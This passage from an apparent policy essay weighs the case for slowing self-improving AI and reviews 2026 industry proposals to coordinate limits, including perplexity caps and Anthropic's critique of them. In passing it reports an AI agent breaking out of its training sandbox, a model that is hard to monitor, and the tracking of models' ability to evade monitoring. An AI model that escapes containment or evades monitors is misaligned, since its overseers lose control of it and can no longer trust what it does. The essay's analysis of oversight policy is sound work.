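Clune thinks the benefits will probably outweigh the risks, because superintelligent AI could cure diseases, create abundance and reduce damage to the environment. In Conitzer's terms, Clune thinks r is fairly low. On this view, slowing down means that people will die of diseases that AI could have cured.

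How much patients would lose from slower self-improvement depends on how much of the wait for a cure AI could shorten. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, which Conitzer quotes, points out that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". If a cure needs a ten-year trial, developing the AI a year later may delay the cure by a year, but making the AI ten times as clever won't make the trial ten times as fast. Patients would lose more where the main obstacle is finding the drug.

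Clune also believes that people will inevitably build self-improving AI, so those who care about safety should help to build it. This is a good reason if careful developers can make the technology safer, a possibility that Conitzer's game leaves out. But in a Stag Hunt, developers can all start simply because each expects the others to. Another company may also speed up the race, even if its founders joined to make it safer.

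Clune also argues that self-improving methods can make AI safer. Clune and others at the company have worked on methods that automatically find surprising abilities and failures in leading models, which can help developers fix them. Such methods could make a gate's tests broader and cheaper, but they can't show that a successor has no failures left.

### Proposals for sharing the cost

The leading companies have begun to discuss slowing down together. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic encouraged work on how to slow or pause the technology. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for companies to coordinate the pace of development. In September, Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons.

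In November Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits, with perplexity as a shared measure, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

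Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, developed the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

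Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They say that when an agent broke out of its training sandbox in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". A company will therefore sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage on its own, at least temporarily after a serious incident. But OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra that month, despite finding it much harder to monitor than earlier models.

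Constantin notes that their proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In a Stag Hunt, good information about what the others are doing might be enough to keep companies in the agreement. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agreement also needs penalties, because a company gains by cheating even when it knows that everyone else is complying.

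The companies have started to share some information. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures even though he said this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have.

In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he sees three drawbacks in a limit based on pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity).

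Pretraining loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and does not capture what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

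A company could also easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. If the agreement limited only the first stage of training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has found evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on the wrong measure could therefore reduce models' capability somewhat while making them more dangerous.

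The capacity limit proposed by Wang and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it is only as reliable as the capacity estimate behind it. A loose estimate would cause many good changes to be rejected, and a wrong one could let an agent exceed the limit unnoticed.

Kaplan suggests tracking, alongside loss, how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring capability after all training makes it harder for a company to hide progress in reinforcement learning than measuring loss does. The research speedup is the most directly relevant to recursive self-improvement, but rivals would find it hard to verify, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's review show.
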